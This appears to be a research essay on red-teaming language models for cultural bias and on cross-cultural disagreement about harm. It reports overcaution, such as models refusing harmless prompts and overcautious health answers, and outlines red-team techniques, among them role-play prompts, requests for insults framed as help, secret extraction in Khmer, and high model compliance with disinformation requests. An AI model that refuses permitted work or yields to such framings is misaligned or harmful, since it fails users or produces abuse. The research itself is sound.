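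To find a harm, a tester has to know what to look for, get the system to produce it, and recognise it in the answer. Belonging to the affected community might help with all of these or only some. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, describes a case where it could help with recognition. A tester asked a model to write a dialogue between three Singaporean prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and illegal drug use, and to give them suitable names. The model called the gambler Kok Wei, the drinker Siva and the drug user Razif. A Singaporean would recognise these as Chinese, Indian and Malay names, but most readers elsewhere would see an ordinary story. The tester flagged the answer because each man's crime matched a stereotype about his ethnic group.

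The red-teamer needed local knowledge to think of this request and to notice what was wrong with the answer, but anybody could have typed the request. The answer is weak evidence of bias by itself, since a model that matched the three crimes to the three men at random would give it one time in six.

### The matching experiment

Weidinger and colleagues tested directly whether members of a demographic group are better than outsiders at provoking harmful output about that group, and stricter in judging it. Of their 313 participants, all living in the United States, 225 attacked the model and 286 annotated or arbitrated, so most did both. When the task was to provoke hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions named a group by race, gender or both, such as Black women. Members of that group (the in-group) carried out half of the attacks targeting it, and non-members (the out-group) carried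 out the other half. The researchers also had out-group annotators judge some of these conversations, to compare their judgements with the in-group's.

| Outcome | In-group | Out-group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
| Attacker broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Annotator found a violation: hate speech | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Annotator found a violation: stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
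| Annotator found a violation: both rules combined | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two groups were really the same. Neither difference between the attackers is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, and the two are in opposite directions.

Insiders and outsiders may still differ in how well they attack. A rough 95% confidence interval for the insiders' advantage, calculated from the p-values, runs from −9 to +3 percentage points for the assigned rule and from −1 to +13 points for any rule. Insiders are therefore unlikely to have been much better at the task they were given, but they could have been considerably better at making the model misbehave in general.

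Another weakness of the figures for breaking any rule is that they probably reflect the attackers' own judgement. Annotators rated only the assigned rule, while attackers noted after each conversation whether the model had broken that rule or any other. Insiders who notice harm more readily would report more successes even if they didn't provoke more harm.

The instructions also named the target, which may have removed much of the insiders' advantage, because that is the knowledge outsiders are most likely to lack. The attackers also all lived in one country, where most adults have heard the common stereotypes about race and gender. A white American can know what prejudiced people say about Black women, but might have no idea what people in Bangkok say about people from Isan. The experiment suggests that outsiders can provoke a familiar prejudice once someone tells them whom to target, but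 it did not test whether they would have thought of the target themselves. The researchers matched attackers to targets mainly because insiders might imitate real abuse more accurately. The experiment measured only how often attacks succeeded, which can't show whether the insiders' imitations were more accurate.

Some groups had very few insiders. About 7% of the participants were Asian (roughly 23 people) and 2% were non-binary (roughly six), so the averages are weak evidence of whether matching matters for attacks on these groups.

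The annotators' results are clearer, at least for hate speech. With only out-group annotators, the exercise would have recorded almost a fifth fewer hate speech violations. The experiment did not establish a difference for stereotypes. The paper's text gives the out-group's combined rate as 30%, which would make the overall gap 15 points instead of six, but its tables give 39% and 38%, so the 30% is probably an error. Even 39% is slightly odd, because the out-group's rate was 41% for each rule separately and a combined rate cannot be lower than both of its parts. The hate speech result doesn't depend on the combined rate.

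The two groups of annotators mostly read different conversations. In-group members alone judged 59% of the conversations, out-group members alone judged 24%, and both groups judged 17%. Part of the gap could therefore come from differences between the conversations, unless the researchers assigned them at random.

Still, the annotators' written reasons suggest that the two groups noticed different things. In-group annotators objected more often to indirect references to their group and to "positive" stereotypes. Out-group annotators were more likely to excuse an answer because the model had added a disclaimer or refused, but they seemed stricter when the model failed to object to something offensive a user said. Changing the annotators may therefore change which failures a developer finds, as well as how many.

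### What Singapore's testers knew to look for

In November 2024, IMDA and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence brought 54 experts from nine Asian countries to Singapore to look for cultural bias in four models. Most were specialists in languages, culture or society and had no background in AI. The organisers first asked them which prejudices mattered in their countries, rather than assigning them groups to target. The experts started with nine categories, based largely on an American collection of test questions called BBQ, then voted for the three that concerned them most and could add their own.

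| Country | Priorities, in order | A prejudice the experts described |
|---|---|---|
| China | National identity, geography, gender | People from Shanghai are cunning |
| India | Caste, religion, gender | Brahmins are more intelligent |
| Indonesia | Socio-economic status, geography, religion | Eastern Indonesia is primitive |
| Japan | Gender, socio-economic status, race or ethnicity | Foreigners break rules |
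| Malaysia | Race or ethnicity, religion, socio-economic status | Chinese people care about money |
| Singapore | Race or ethnicity, religion, socio-economic status | Poorer people are lazy |
| South Korea | Gender, geography, physical appearance | Women misuse menstrual leave to run errands |
| Thailand | National identity, socio-economic status, geography | Rural people are unsophisticated |
| Vietnam | Geography, gender, age | Older people are wiser than the young |

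BBQ has no category for caste or for regions within a country, but the Indian experts ranked caste first, and five of the nine countries put geography in their top three. No country chose disability or sexual orientation. The same category can also cover opposite prejudices. The experts said age bias in Vietnam tends to work against the young, while testers in the West usually worry about bias against the old.

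A foreign tester working from the American list would have missed some of the experts' main concerns, which is good evidence that local people know what to look for. It is not conclusive, because nobody asked outsiders to draw up a list for comparison, and a well-read foreigner would surely have thought of caste. Unlike Weidinger's in-group, the experts belonged to the country but not necessarily to the group that suffers from the prejudice. A professor from Seoul, for example, can describe what people say about Jeolla without having experienced that prejudice.

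The experts posed as ordinary users. One sample prompt in their instructions was from someone who doubted whether to keep a new colleague who might soon be pregnant, and wanted help raising this with the boss. In half a day the experts flagged 2,209 answers, of which annotators accepted 1,335 as biased. IMDA reports that 86.1% of these successes took a single prompt. The scoring encouraged this by awarding three points for a success with one prompt and only one point for a success with three. The figure therefore exaggerates how often one prompt is enough, but it shows that many ordinary-looking questions can draw a biased answer.

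Questions that invited flattering stereotypes worked particularly well, such as which Korean province has the prettiest people or which Chinese city is the richest. Weidinger's in-group annotators were also more alert to such compliments, and an outsider who thinks of bias as insult might never try them. But some of the successes are doubtful. One tester listed three people, from Seoul, Jeolla and Gyeongsang, and begged the model to say which was the prettiest. It chose the person from Seoul, who was listed first, and IMDA warns that models may simply pick the first option in such questions. Asking again with the people in a different order would have shown whether the model had a preference.

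Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the successes and English for 30.6%. Annotators accepted 67.2% of the flagged answers in regional languages and 49.2% in English. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but acknowledges that the testers' language skills influenced the result. Someone who writes subtle Thai and plain English will produce better attacks in Thai, even if the model is equally safe in both. The judges also differed, as each country had an annotator proficient in its language, while staff affiliated with IMDA scored the English answers. The percentages leave out every attempt that the testers chose not to flag, so they are not attack success rates.

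The gap between languages was widest for biases peculiar to one country, such as caste bias in India, which the organisers treated as a separate category. Annotators accepted 77.3% of the flagged answers in this category in regional languages, the highest share of any category, and 44.3% in English, the lowest. The exercise can't establish whether the experts were much better at provoking such biases in their own languages or the staff who scored the English answers failed to recognise them.

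A 2026 follow-up avoided the problem of recognition by counting an attack as successful only if it produced a specific piece of text. More than 80 participants from 14 countries tried to extract hidden data from simulated apps. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), which gives the first observations, reports that one participant needed over an hour and 58 techniques to get the data in English. In Khmer, the same app revealed it immediately when asked whether it knew any special words. This is a single case, but it shows that an attack can require knowledge of a language without requiring any experience of prejudice.

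### How experience becomes an attack

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited people who had suffered from the stereotype they were testing. In South Korea, *jibangdae* is a derogatory word for universities outside the Seoul area, whose graduates may face discrimination in hiring, dating and marriage. Twenty students and graduates of these universities each spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, produce stereotypes about people like them. The researchers gave them a few general templates, such as asking the model to play a prejudiced character. The participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful.

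Many attacks drew on the participants' own lives. One participant worked as a private tutor and had heard that parents in competitive neighbourhoods wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. He asked the model to imagine such a parent interviewing a *jibangdae* graduate, then phoning a friend to gossip about the tutor. The model added its own insults about the tutor's shabby looks and lack of confidence. Another participant framed a request for insults as a request for help, inventing a friend who was about to meet a snobbish acquaintance and asking for a list of everything the acquaintance might say so that the friend could prepare.

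The participants also took it as a sign to press further when an answer caused the same unease as a real encounter. One said that people without the experience "can't ask deeper questions". The attacks averaged 6.7 exchanges, and the longest ran to 26. Singapore's limit of three prompts would have ruled out many of them, so a short format may keep insiders from using some of what they know.

The participants also objected to answers that an outsider might have accepted. Some replies described discrimination against *jibangdae* graduates as a fact of life and advised them to overcome it by their own efforts. The participants consistently considered this harmful because it treated a social problem as a personal one. In Weidinger's experiment, by contrast, the out-group seemed more troubled when a model left prejudice unchallenged. The two studies concern different prejudices in different countries,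 and together they give no simple rule about which group will be stricter.

Kim and colleagues had no out-group for comparison, a limitation they acknowledge, and they call for a direct comparison of in-group and out-group testers. Graduates of prestigious universities in Seoul might have done just as well as the participants, since some will have heard the same remarks from friends who felt free to make them. The participants also judged their own attacks, so their 63% success rate is not comparable with rates from other studies. Their belief that outsiders would ask shallower questions is plausible, but the study did not test it.

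Automated red-teaming offers some indirect evidence. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite harmful prompts from the point of view of invented people. Giving these people everyday details such as age, occupation and family mainly made the prompts more varied, while giving them a motive and relevant expertise, such as a political strategist's, made the prompts succeed more often. If real people are similar, a tester's background may affect where they look more than how often they succeed, which would fit the results of the matching experiment. But the researchers warn that such personas fall well short of real experience and can be stereotypes, so they are a poor substitute for a trial with people.

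### Harm to red-teamers

An insider who succeeds in this work has persuaded a machine to insult them. Kim and colleagues measured the effects with questionnaires before and after the 45 minutes. They reported the size of most changes as Cohen's d:

d = average change / standard deviation of the changes

By convention, a value of 0.8 or more is large.

| Measure | Change | Size (d) |
|---|---|---|
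| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative emotion | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma against the group | Rose | 0.71 |
| Esteem for the group | Fell | 0.47 |
| Individual self-esteem | No significant change | – |
| Positive emotion | No significant change | – |

The increase in distress is very unlikely to be due to chance. The fall in esteem for the group is less certain, because its p-value was 0.049, just below the usual threshold.

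Five of the 20 participants had reactions that worried the researchers, including a pounding heartbeat, shame, and a feeling that their future might not turn out well. Some began to accept what the model told them. One said "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me" because the model had learned from so many people. A participant whose attacks all failed was also ashamed of having repeatedly tried to make the chatbot call *jibangdae* students inferior.

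The researchers had turned away seven applicants who showed symptoms linked to trauma, so people recruited without such screening might fare worse. But spending 45 minutes getting a chatbot to say cruel things could upset anyone, and without a control group, the study can't show how much of the distress arose because the participants were attacking their own identity. The researchers also didn't follow up with the participants, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted.

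Most participants nevertheless described the experience as worthwhile. They were proud of their successful attacks, felt they understood AI better, and hoped to protect other people like them. Fourteen said 45 minutes was too short. The evidence for these benefits is weaker than the evidence for the drawbacks, because it comes from interviews with volunteers, and the questionnaires showed no rise in self-esteem or positive emotion.

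Red-teaming can harm outsiders too. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) compares red-teamers with content moderators. Moderators review disturbing material that other people have posted, while red-teamers have to help create it, for example by adopting the coded language of white supremacists. Earlier interviews and press reports describe red-teamers with guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts. The paper also cites a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people gave electric shocks to a simulated learner. They knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress, even when they communicated with her only through text.

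This argument relies largely on analogy with other work and doesn't include an estimate of how many red-teamers are harmed. The crowdworkers in Anthropic's 2022 exercise generally felt positive about the task, so the risk probably depends heavily on the subject, the hours and the person. Employers have begun to acknowledge the risk. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's AI red team, warns that testers may see a disproportionate amount of disturbing material and recommends support for their mental health.

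Distress may also make the test less thorough. Deng and colleagues asked 11 professionals to write their own personas for red-teaming and found them more reluctant to pursue harmful content when they wrote as themselves. One said writing "I" felt "too close". Some of Kim's participants hesitated for similar reasons. Insiders may therefore think of better attacks on their own group but stop before seeing the worst answers.

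Kim and colleagues paid participants in full even if they stopped early, had a counselling psychologist watch for signs of distress, and ended with a breathing exercise and a debriefing. They did not test which of these measures helped. They also suggest rewarding testers for collecting good answers. In their exercise, only a discriminatory answer counted as a success, although several participants found it comforting when the model refused or took their side.

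Another way to reduce the burden would be for community members to choose what to test and judge the answers, while willing outsiders carried out the attacks. This would fit the advice of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues to build test scenarios around the needs and expectations of specific communities. The matching experiment suggests that the attacks might succeed almost as often, at least for prejudices that the outsiders already know. But judges would still have to read the abuse, and outsiders working from a list might miss the follow-up questions that Kim's participants drew from experience. Many of those participants also valued the chance to attack the system themselves, which they would lose if a developer reserved that job for outsiders.

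## Who decides what counts as harm

Even if outsiders carry out the attacks and community members judge the answers, the developer still has to decide whose judgement counts. If the tested and target populations disagree about which answers are harmful, the failure rate can differ between them even when both send the same prompts, a problem known as concept shift.

To measure concept shift, researchers need people from different places to judge the same material, and few have collected such judgements.

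### Four collections of judgements

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains judgements of red-teaming conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In one set, 173 annotators in the United States and India judged 990 conversations, with 60–70 judgements for each. In a second set of 350, 123 Americans and a safety expert judged every conversation.

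*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records 8,011 conversations in which 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to 21 language models about subjects they chose and scored the replies. The conversations show what different people ask and which answers they prefer, but two people seldom judged the same answer.

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *D3CODE*, asked 4,309 people in 21 countries how offensive they found 4,554 comments from social media. At least three people from each of eight world regions judged every comment. Annotators from different regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation, and their disagreements did not split neatly between the West and everywhere else. For example, most annotators in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries found one comment about transgender athletes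 offensive, while most in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, and the regions around India and China did not.

The fourth collection, *DIASAFETY-CC*, is much smaller. Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar had three Nigerian and three Indian volunteers judge 1,095 chatbot replies that already had safety labels. The researchers describe the original labels as reflecting Western culture. Those labels marked 501 replies as unsafe, and the new ones marked 959.

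Some of that difference comes from the procedure. Ajayi and colleagues counted a reply as unsafe if three of the six volunteers objected, so an even split was enough. In two of the five categories, a classifier had produced the original labels and people had checked only a sample. But in the biased-opinions category, where the original labels did not come from a classifier, the number of the 221 replies counted as unsafe also rose, from 98 to 218.

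The volunteers' written reasons help explain this. They often objected to inoffensive replies that didn't challenge a user's prejudice or swearing, because they took this as agreement. They also objected to medical suggestions, even when the chatbot admitted it was unsure. In one example, a user asked whether a type of pneumonia required steroids. The chatbot said it didn't know, then warned that the user's blood pressure would "skyrocket" without them. Steroids tend to raise blood pressure, so the warning was bad advice in any culture.

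Six volunteers cannot represent two countries, and even those from the same country didn't always agree. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the Indians scored 0.42 and the Nigerians 0.19. All four collections are also mainly or entirely in English, so their annotators had to know it. People who read English well may have more in common with each other than with others in their own countries, in which case these collections understate the differences between populations.

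### How much culture explains

Annotators in two countries may disagree because one group is younger or has more women, rather than because the countries have different norms. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*. They followed citations from well-known safety datasets and searched major conferences, finding 1,062 candidate records. Only eight datasets, including DICES, PRISM and D3CODE, recorded both the annotators' demographics and where they came from.

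To measure culture across all eight, the researchers used a map by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, based on the World Values Survey of people's beliefs in many countries. One axis of the map runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and political participation. Countries with similar values and histories form a cultural zone, even if they are far apart. For example, the Philippines belongs to the Latin American zone.

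Saakyan and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to each dataset. For ratings on a scale, it has the form

H_ij = β₀ + β_D D_i + β_C C_i + u_i + v_j + ε_ij

H_ij is the rating that annotator i gives item j. D_i is the annotator's age, gender and, where known, ethnicity, and C_i is the annotator's cultural zone. u_i accounts for some annotators being stricter than others for reasons the model doesn't include, v_j accounts for some items being worse than others, and ε_ij is the residual. If the model fits significantly better with C_i than without it, culture helps to predict ratings beyond what demographics predict.

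It did so in six of the eight datasets. The two exceptions had limited variety among their annotators. In one, all of them lived in Britain or the United States, although many were born elsewhere. In the other, 97% belonged to a single zone.

Adding cultural zones to the model had a real but small effect, reducing the unexplained variance between annotators by about 5% on average. That average depends heavily on one dataset, CulturalFrames, where the reduction was 18.5%. Annotators from each culture judged their own set of images there, so differences between people are hard to separate from differences between images. Without CulturalFrames, the average reduction is 2.7%. Adding age, gender and ethnicity to a model that had neither demographics nor culture did little better, with an average reduction of about 5%.

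Individuals therefore differ far more than cultural zones do. Davani and colleagues likewise found that people in the same region agreed with each other only slightly more than with people elsewhere. On a scale like the one above, agreement was 0.14 among North Americans and 0.11 between them and everyone else. In the region around China, both figures were 0.09.

Shared training doesn't guarantee agreement either. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) compared mental health experts who scored the same chatbot replies. In 170 cases, one expert scored a reply 4 for how well it kept appropriate boundaries, and in 163 of those cases a colleague scored the same reply 2. *PluriHarms* (2026) collected 15,000 ratings from 100 people and found that disagreement depended partly on education and personal experience of toxic behaviour, which mattered more for some prompts than for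 others.

A small cultural effect can still change the majority verdict. Suppose 45% of one population and 55% of another object to an answer. If the populations are the same size, population membership explains only 1% of the variance in individual verdicts. Yet most people in the first population would judge the answer safe, while most in the second would judge it harmful. A developer who relies on majority votes therefore needs to know how many answers have votes this close.

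### Answers that only one culture rejects

Saakyan and colleagues estimated how many items a test would wrongly pass if it left out one kind of culture. They divided the Inglehart–Welzel map into four quadrants, based on whether a culture's values are traditional or secular and whether they emphasize survival or self-expression. An item is culturally sensitive if it would be judged unsafe in exactly one quadrant.

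A quadrant's annotators are only a sample, so the method estimates the chance that a majority of the whole quadrant would object. If k of n annotators object, and every possible rate of objection θ was equally likely beforehand (a uniform prior), then θ follows the distribution Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k). The chance that a majority objects is

H_q = P(θ_q > 0.5)

The sensitivity score for a quadrant q multiplies this by the chance that each other quadrant would accept the item:

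S_q = H_q × Π (1 − H_r), for every other quadrant r

The researchers flagged an item if S_q was above 0.5 for exactly one quadrant. A quadrant counted only if it had at least three annotators, who generally could not all be of the same gender, age group or ethnicity.

One published example is a comment from D3CODE that begins "Disgusting!" and asks how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church will need to "wise up". None of the eight annotators from the secular, self-expression quadrant found it offensive, while all five from the traditional, self-expression quadrant did. With a uniform prior, the chance that a majority objects is 0.5⁹ = 0.002 in the first quadrant and 1 − 0.5⁶ = 0.984 in the second. If these are the only two valid quadrants, the score is 0.984 × (1 − 0.002) = 0.98.

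Cases this clear are very rare. Only about three of the 4,453 analysable D3CODE comments scored above 0.95. Across six datasets, the average share of sensitive items fell from 10.5% at a threshold of 0.5 to 3.4% at 0.7 and 0.4% at 0.9.

The table shows the four largest of these datasets. DIVE contains AI-generated images, and CREHate contains social media posts judged by people from Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. The last four columns show how many items only that quadrant rejected at the lower threshold.

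| Dataset | Sensitive (S > 0.5) | Sensitive (S > 0.7) | Secular, self-expression | Secular, survival | Traditional, survival | Traditional, self-expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | 13.9% | 5.6% | 27 | 9 | 85 | 2 |
| DICES-990 | 13.1% | 7.5% | 23 | – | 107 | – |
| D3CODE | 10.9% | 3.4% | 126 | 12 | 289 | 58 |
| CREHate | 11.1% | 2.6% | 33 | 92 | – | 49 |

A good deal of the 10% figure is probably due to chance. The smallest panels the method allows have three annotators in each of two quadrants. If two people in one quadrant object and nobody in the other does, the score is 0.64 and the item counts as sensitive. With panels this small, even if the two quadrants had identical norms and each person had a 40% chance of objecting, the method would flag about 21% of items at the threshold of 0.5 and about 3% at 0.7. Most items had more annotators, so the real error should be smaller,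 but the stricter threshold seems safer. Davani and colleagues also chose many of their comments because earlier annotators had disagreed about them, so ordinary material might contain fewer sensitive items.

The method can also miss disagreements. If two quadrants reject an item and two accept it, the item doesn't count as sensitive, even though a developer whose annotators all came from the accepting quadrants would pass it.

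DICES provides the firmest evidence, because each conversation had about 52 usable judgements and the annotators came from only two countries. The researchers estimate that most Americans would find 127 of the 990 conversations unsafe, while most Indians would find 223 unsafe. A developer could therefore report a failure rate of 12.8% with American annotators or 22.5% with Indian ones, for the same replies to the same prompts. This comparison directly measures concept shift, but only for the testers' conversations. Indian users might raise other subjects, on which the gap could be wider or narrower.

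Some of the gaps may reflect how people use a rating scale. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) note that some people choose mainly the ends of a scale while others stay near the middle, so two groups can judge an item equally severe but score it differently. This matters for D3CODE because Saakyan and colleagues counted every rating above "not offensive at all" as a vote for unsafe, whether the rater found the comment faintly rude or was appalled by it. Mishra and colleagues propose checking whether a group's higher scores go to the items that trained annotators, or other members of the crowd, also consider worse. A developer could use this check to distinguish a stricter group from one that merely uses higher numbers.

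### Asking a language model to stand in

Recruiting annotators from every culture is expensive, so developers may want to have a language model imitate them. Saakyan and colleagues tested how well four fairly small models could predict whether people in each of the four quadrants would find an item unsafe. They trained DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B on human judgements, and gave Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano descriptions of each quadrant's values.

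The models did better on DICES and CREHate than a rule that calls everything unsafe. On D3CODE, the only dataset in this test with all four quadrants, they didn't consistently beat that rule. They did especially badly on the secular, survival quadrant and the traditional, self-expression one. The researchers conclude that such models should not replace human annotators. Larger models might do better, but nobody should assume so without checking them against people.

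*CuRSE-Bench* (2026), an image safety test published in November, still uses simulated personas from six world regions as judges. Every persona gave the highest harm scores to material specific to its own region. This may match what real people in those regions think, or it may show only that the model follows its assigned personas consistently. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found little agreement among automated judges about cultural sensitivity in several languages.

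A more modest use of a model is to pick out items for people to review. Saakyan and colleagues trained DeBERTa and Gemma to tell culturally sensitive comments from those that every quadrant accepted. Gemma's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.72, and DeBERTa's was 0.71. Calling every comment sensitive would have scored 0.67, so the improvement was small, and for DeBERTa not statistically significant. The trained models also failed to find sensitive items in the other datasets. They could help a developer who already has many local judgements of similar material, but would be of little use to one who has just entered a new market.

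### Whose norms should apply

Developers cannot decide what to do about these disagreements through better measurement alone. Davani and colleagues state that their results don't make any cultural group's labels more correct than another's, and that a group's tendency to take offence doesn't by itself justify a different policy for that group. Somebody has to choose a standard, and researchers disagree about how.

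Some people want AI systems to meet one minimum standard everywhere. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), a workshop paper, argues that these systems should always be competent, accurate, honest and lawful, and should adapt to local values only within those limits. People would then keep basic protection wherever they live and whatever their neighbours believe. A developer could also run the same core test in every country.

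Deciding what belongs in the minimum standard is difficult. *Positive Alignment* (2026) lists values that recur in many cultures, including physical and psychological safety and the ability to form relationships, but warns that developers cannot assume a worldwide consensus even on these. Some traditions rank them below collective stability or the authority of institutions. Lawfulness is a particularly awkward requirement because laws differ between countries and some are unjust. *Blind Refusal* (2026) describes models refusing to help people get around rules even when the rules are illegitimate or absurd. A minimum standard that included obedience to local law would sometimes require such refusals.

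Others would defer more to local norms, since local people have to live with the system. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026) bases its tests for each place on local laws, religions and social customs, and has its automated judge assess safety separately from cultural appropriateness. The distinction is useful because a reply that helps someone build a bomb is dangerous anywhere, while a joke about a monarch may be harmless in one country and grossly offensive in another. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) also favours fitting norms to context, but acknowledges that malicious users could exploit the flexibility. For example, someone could claim to live wherever the rules are loosest.

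A local norm may also come from the government rather than the people. *PowerBench* (2026) cites research by Pan and Xu, who found that Chinese-made models were more likely to refuse questions about China's politics when asked in Chinese than in English. A developer who treated such refusals as the standard for Chinese users would be enforcing censorship, whatever those users wanted.

Even a free and honest local vote can leave minorities unprotected. Suppose 5% of a country's people belong to a minority, all of them find an answer harmful, and nobody else does. A panel of five randomly chosen local annotators would include no member of the minority 77% of the time. Minority members would outvote the others in only about one panel in 860. Hiring more local annotators would make the result worse for the minority, because a larger panel reflects the majority's view more reliably. The sensitivity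 score has the same weakness, since it is meant to identify the majority view in each quadrant.

Kirk and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in their American data when they simulated random groups of 100 people choosing one model for everybody. Compared with representative groups, all-white groups tended to choose models that suited the whole population better but suited non-white people worse. No model satisfied most people, since even the most popular one was chosen less than half the time when it appeared alongside a few others.

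One response is to give priority to the people an answer would harm, because they would suffer the harm and may know more about it. Kirk and colleagues raise the possibility that a person's position affects their standing to define harm, and members of the targeted groups in Weidinger's experiment flagged more hate speech than outsiders did. A CREHate post that wishes Uganda well in fighting "violent homosexuality" shows why this might matter. Eleven of 15 annotators from the secular, self-expression quadrant judged it harmful, compared with one of five from the secular, survival quadrant, which gives a score of 0.86 if no other quadrant counts. None of CREHate's five countries is Uganda, so we can't infer from these votes what Ugandans think. But even if most Ugandans approved of the post, gay Ugandans would still have a strong reason to object to a chatbot that wrote it.

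Giving priority to those harmed is harder when both sides can claim an injury. A Catholic may feel insulted by the comment about the Church, while someone abused by a priest may want to write that comment. If any group's objection were decisive, a chatbot could hardly criticise a religion, a government or a political movement. Saakyan and colleagues warn that always siding with the group that labels an item unsafe could lead to over-refusal and censorship.

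These positions conflict less if they apply to different harms. The case for a single minimum standard is strongest for serious and irreversible harms, such as help with violence, where a local majority's approval shouldn't count for much. Deferring to local standards seems more reasonable for manners, humour and taste, where outsiders have little authority. Attacks on a minority fall between the two. The minority's own judgement deserves extra weight there, but not a veto over every criticism. This division still leaves hard cases, because people who disagree about an answer often disagree about how serious its harm is.

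### When the test is too strict

Testers who use imported norms can also reject answers that local users find harmless. The secular, self-expression quadrant, which includes the United States, was the only one to reject 209 items in the table's four datasets. A developer who applied its judgments elsewhere would record failures that most people there wouldn't consider failures, and might then train the system to refuse harmless requests.

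Official standards can be stricter than users' norms even within one country. In the American part of DICES, the safety expert and the majority of ordinary annotators disagreed about 34% of the conversations. Only the expert considered the conversation unsafe in 30% of cases, and only the majority did in 4%. The in-house experts who supplied these labels also write the guidelines for other annotators, so a company's tests may reflect the experts' standard rather than its customers'. But the experts may be recognising dangers that ordinary people overlook, such as bad medical advice. The researchers had also deliberately included many conversations that experts had marked as unsafe.

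Strictness has drawbacks for users. *Blind Refusal* cites a test of 32 leading models in which safer models tended to refuse harmless requests more often (rank correlation 0.89). PRISM participants gave markedly lower scores to replies that refused to engage.

Some of this strictness depends on the request being in English. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 with neutral prompts about different kinds of people. The model refused 169 in English and none in Swahili, and more than 60% of the refusals concerned race or ethnicity. Because the prompts were harmless, copying the English behaviour into Swahili would have made the system worse. A developer who took the English behaviour as the standard would nevertheless conclude that the Swahili version lacked a safeguard.

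Local reviewers may also reject an imported "harmless" label. Neuwinger and colleagues adapted English prompts, kept the original labels, and received 15 sets of reviews in 11 languages. The reviewers confirmed 91% of the "harmful" labels they checked but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, partly because some thought a fictional or softened request still had a harmful aim. The reviewers also interpreted the instructions differently, so these disagreements don't show whether the original labels were wrong.

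Health advice shows how hard it can be to say which error is worse. The Nigerian and Indian volunteers judged 211 of 259 professional-advice replies unsafe, compared with 93 in the original labels. *Position: The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) argues that overcautious health answers are unethical and dangerous. All six volunteers had university degrees, and four lived outside the country where they were born. Someone in rural Nigeria who cannot easily see a doctor might prefer an uncertain answer to none, and a developer who treated the volunteers' judgments as representative of Nigeria would not learn of that preference.

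## Which weaknesses carry over between populations

Users in different countries may disagree about what counts as harm, but they usually talk to the same model. A company normally trains one set of weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, and serves it everywhere. If those weights make the model write malware for anyone who claims to be a security researcher, the claim works in every country, so a tester in one country can find the weakness for all of them.

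The case that weaknesses carry over is even stronger for deliberate misuse. If red-teamers can get a dangerous answer in one language, attackers who speak any other language can get it too by using translation software. This doesn't apply to people who come across a harmful answer by accident, since they would see it only if the model also fails in the language they normally use.

A failure found in the tested population carries over if the model fails in the same way for the target population. Training that fixes the failure for the tested population may not fix it for the target population. For example, a developer might discover that a model explains how to make a poison when asked in English and train it to stop, but the model might still explain it when asked in Hindi.

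### Disinformation in two countries

In *Anecdoctoring*, Cuevas, Dash and colleagues (2025) studied misinformation, whose content differs greatly from place to place. They collected 9,815 articles by fact-checkers in the United States and India, written in English, Spanish or Hindi, and left out any that found a claim to be true. A program grouped related claims into 501 narratives, such as a set of stories linking celebrities' deaths to the COVID-19 vaccine. For each narrative, GPT-4o listed the people, places and organisations involved and the connections between them, then used this list to write a request for a misleading tweet. The researchers sent the requests to four models.

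The narratives were overwhelmingly local. The researchers grouped the articles separately for each country and language, and also all together. When all the articles were grouped together, 95% of clusters drew most of their claims from a single language in a single country. None of the five people who appeared most often in the American narratives were in the top five for India, although the lists for two languages in the same country overlapped strongly. A tester who translated American requests into Hindi would have missed most of what Indian fact-checkers were dealing with.

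The table shows how often each model complied.

| Model | English, US | Spanish, US | English, India | Hindi, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.1% | 87.8% | 88.0% | 94.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.4% | 97.3% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.6% | 55.4% | 85.5% | 93.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.4% | 17.6% | 36.1% | 39.3% |

Both GPT models complied with over 80% of requests for disinformation in all four groups, and the larger Llama model did so in three. Although the content of the disinformation was local, GPT-4o complied at almost the same rate for American and Indian stories in English. Someone who had tested it only on the American stories would have predicted the Indian rate accurately without knowing anything about Indian politics.

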